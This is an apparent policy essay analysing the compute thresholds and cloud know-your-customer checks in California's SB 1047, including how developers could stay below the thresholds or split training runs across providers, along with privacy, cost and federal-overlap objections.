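According to the California Legislature's April 2024 analysis, Wiener argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with the number of operations used to train it, although its performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests suggested that they showed warning signs but did not yet have hazardous capabilities. Wiener thought it prudent to begin testing at ten times that size, so he set the threshold at 10^26 as a precaution, although no one had shown that models become dangerous at that point.

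A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that a small model could be riskier than a large one. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, made a similar objection to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* warned that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The concern about missed models applies equally to SB 1047. The burden on open-source projects matters less for customer checks, which would have treated open-source developers like any other customer.

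Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed federal customer checks the year before Wiener introduced SB 1047. They accept that some specialized models that needed little computing already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. They would leave those models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to cover every model would mean collecting too much information to be useful. This answer is reasonable for specialized models but less convincing for general-purpose models if they also come to need less computing.

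### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows that the strongest models used more.

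Under SB 1047, a cloud provider would still have had to check Anthropic as a customer because of its heavy use of computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a hundred times the minimum cost of a newly trained covered model. The provider would then have had to assess whether Anthropic intended to train a covered model. For most of that year's releases the correct answer would have been no, so the provider would have had records on Anthropic, but the developer's duties would not have applied to those models.

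The gap would have been bigger for a less prominent developer. If a company could train a comparable model with 5 × 10^25 operations and rented little other computing power, no operator would have had to ask its name, even though the checks were meant for unknown customers. backslashN raises the same worry about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of machines, because the unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

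Such a company may not exist yet. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, they would need more operations for the same result. Developers also use computing for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that total use can be two to four times that of the final training run, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations could bring its developer's total to 10^26 or more. This additional use helps the threshold identify an operator only if the developer does all the work with that operator. The threshold also becomes less reliable as efficient methods spread, and McCandlish expects AI systems that do research to speed up those methods further.

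### Large runs on smaller groups of machines

A group of machines below the bill's threshold can still complete a covered run if it runs long enough. The table gives the time needed for 10^26 operations. The number of H100s is based on dense 8-bit precision.

| Capacity | H100s | Days at full rate | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 OP/s (the threshold) | 50,500 | 11.6 | 29 |
| 5 × 10^19 OP/s | 25,300 | 23 | 58 |
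| 2.5 × 10^19 OP/s | 12,600 | 46 | 116 |
| 10^19 OP/s | 5,050 | 116 | 289 |

A group of machines half the required size could therefore complete such a run in about two months. Training at 16-bit precision would take twice as long, or nearly four months. Neither is unusually long. In a July 2024 letter about the bill, Anthropic (2024) noted that training a frontier model "may last several months."

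Real sites, such as Firmus's in Melbourne, fall into this gap. The Firmus site is 8 percent short of the threshold at dense 8-bit precision, but at 40 percent utilisation it could perform 10^26 operations in about 31 days. If a court measured capacity at dense 8-bit precision, Firmus could have rented the whole site to a customer training a covered model without asking who the customer was. If the customer then ignored its duties as a developer, the Attorney General would have had no records from the operator to consult.

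A high threshold would have done little to help smaller providers, because the bill already spared most of them. Its checks began only when a customer used enough computing for a covered model. For a provider with no such customer, falling below the threshold would have saved little beyond the cost of writing the policies and preparing for a shutdown. A provider that did have one would be selling that customer more than $100 million of computing, and could afford to record the customer's name. Egan and Heim's scheme sets no separate minimum speed and would apply to any provider with enough chips to take a customer past the threshold for total operations.

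The speed test did have one practical advantage. An operator well below it would have known from its hardware alone that it was exempt, without having to add up each customer's use. But a threshold of 10^19 OP/s would have done the same for anyone with fewer than about 5,000 H100s.

### What an operator can see

Egan and Heim chose total operations as their measure because cloud providers already have the data. Providers charge for each hour a customer uses each chip, so they can estimate the number of operations from the bill without looking at the customer's code.

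A provider may not know in advance which customers will pass the threshold, because the total builds up over time. Egan and Heim think this will rarely be a problem, since customers have to request thousands of scarce chips ahead of time and contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. They also expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more. For customers near the threshold, they suggest sending warnings at 50 and 80 percent of it and cutting off anyone who reaches it without a completed check.

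SB 1047 made the calculation harder by not specifying what to add up. The checks applied once a customer used computing "sufficient to train a covered model." If this refers to the machines that a customer rents at one time, the bill needed a time limit and did not include one, because almost any number of machines is sufficient if the customer keeps them long enough. For example, 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in four years.

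It could instead refer to the customer's total use, which fits better with a covered model's definition in terms of total operations and cost. That reading requires deciding when the total starts and stops. The bill required a new check "prior to each utilization" by a repeat customer, which suggests that each job or contract counts separately. If so, a customer could stay below the threshold by signing several smaller contracts with the same operator. If the total instead includes all use since the customer opened its account, a company that only runs a chatbot would eventually need a check.

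Under the lower threshold for fine-tuning, a customer can produce a new covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if it already has a covered model to start from. An operator cannot tell from the number of chip-hours whether the customer has one. A cautious operator might have begun its checks at the lower figure, which would have caught more of the efficient training runs of 2026.

Even an operator that measured use correctly would have had trouble telling what a customer was doing. Running a finished model for many users can take as much computing as training one, and some providers offer "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest relying on outward signs, such as the type of machines ordered, the way the chips are networked and the number of chip-hours, which could reveal that a customer's stated purpose doesn't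 match its order. Without such signs, the assessment of intent that SB 1047 required would have depended largely on the customer's word.

Splitting the work among providers is harder to deal with. Suppose a customer needs 1.25 × 10^26 operations and buys a fifth of them from each of five operators. Each operator sees 2.5 × 10^25, which is below both the bill's training and fine-tuning thresholds. Egan and Heim's point that developers prefer one large, well-connected group of machines only partly answers this, because the customer can use the operators in turn, saving the partly trained model and moving it to the next one. On machines that just meet the bill's definition of a computing cluster, each stage would take about a week at 40 percent utilisation.

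Bank customers have used the same tactic. When the United States required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers divided their transactions, and Congress later made this a crime. Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers share information to find customers who divide their computing, perhaps with software that reveals only the customers two companies have in common. They acknowledge that antitrust law might restrict such sharing and that legislation might have to permit it. They would also require providers to identify a customer's ultimate owners, so that one buyer could not avoid detection by using five companies.

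SB 1047 had none of these measures. It required operators to obtain the customer's identity but did not mention the customer's owners, did not prohibit splitting, and gave operators no way to compare records. Its instruction to consider industry best practices might have led some operators to adopt the measures. The bill's checks would probably have worked well for large, open customers but badly against anyone determined to avoid them.

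### Figures that could not keep up

The California Legislature's June analysis gives two reasons for letting a state agency revise the figure of 10^26 operations for covered models. Better training data and model designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union already used that lower figure. Models trained with 10^26 operations might instead prove harmless, and testing them would make little sense once models a hundred times larger existed. Both reasons also apply to the size threshold for a computing cluster, but the bill would not have let the agency revise it. Biden's executive order did let the Commerce Department revise its cluster threshold.

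If the agency had raised the threshold for models, the fixed threshold for clusters would have done little harm. With a model threshold of 10^27 operations, the smallest computing cluster would need 289 days at 40 percent utilisation to complete a covered training run. Many operators would still have met the definition of a cluster, but they would have had few duties without a large enough customer. This also largely answers the complaint that the definition went from covering no known sites in early 2024 to covering dozens in 2026.

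The reply fails if the threshold for models needs to be lowered. At 10^25 operations, a group of machines with a tenth of the required capacity could complete a covered run in 29 days, and its operator would be exempt. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026, even though it expects the change to affect itself more than most of its competitors. In July 2024, to narrow the bill's scope, Anthropic had asked the Legislature to let the agency raise the threshold.

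The agency could have achieved little by lowering the figure, because a newly trained covered model also had to cost more than $100 million. Apart from inflation adjustments, only the Legislature could have changed this minimum. At 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 35 million H100 hours, so they cost more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $2.85 an hour. For a B200 in a GB200 rack, the price would have to exceed $7.20 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations would reach the minimum only at ten times those prices.

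The customer checks had the same weakness because they applied only to computing "sufficient to train a covered model," which also had to meet the cost test. As operations get cheaper, a customer can perform more of them before a check is required, and better training methods let the customer build a capable model with fewer operations. In June, the committee noted that the Legislature might have to change the minimum cost if the price of 10^26 operations fell below it.

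A March 2024 draft of the bill offered a possible solution by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This could have included the efficient Claude models of 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would choose the benchmarks for the comparison, and the provision was gone by June. The test would have been particularly awkward for operators, who would have had to estimate how much computing a customer needed to match a model that might not have existed.

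### Privacy, cost and federal overlap

Other critics objected to the customer checks themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with other trade groups in late August, called them intrusive and argued that they violated customers' privacy and security and could drive customers away from American cloud companies. It also criticized a requirement to predict whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model, although the Assembly committee had replaced that word with "train" in June.

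The privacy objection is weak for names and payment details, which a company selling $100 million of computing would collect anyway. Keeping a record of every access for seven years is more intrusive, since it could show when and where a customer's staff worked. But the operator would not have had to inspect the customer's data or models.

Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to providers in countries with looser rules, and they recommend international agreements to prevent this. A single state would have had even less influence over foreign providers. In the short term, though, a customer that needed tens of thousands of advanced chips would have had few other providers to choose from.

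Egan and Heim expect the cost to be low because few customers would need checks. A broader system, like the one in banking, can be expensive. They cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Rules can also have little effect without serious penalties. Few banks complied with the reporting rules until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. SB 1047's maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was $50,000, a tenth of that amount without adjusting for inflation.

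Anthropic wanted to remove the checks altogether, arguing in its July letter that they duplicated existing federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' safety practices. It did not name the requirements. One candidate is a 2021 Trump order that told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their account holders, but Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that its exact form was still unclear. Another is Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A state law would have survived that revocation, so overlap with federal rules turned out to be a weaker reason for leaving the checks out.

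The Legislature kept the requirements for operators of computing clusters. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) listed them among the issues the amendments had not addressed, but thought the resulting burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the executive branch applied the law judiciously.
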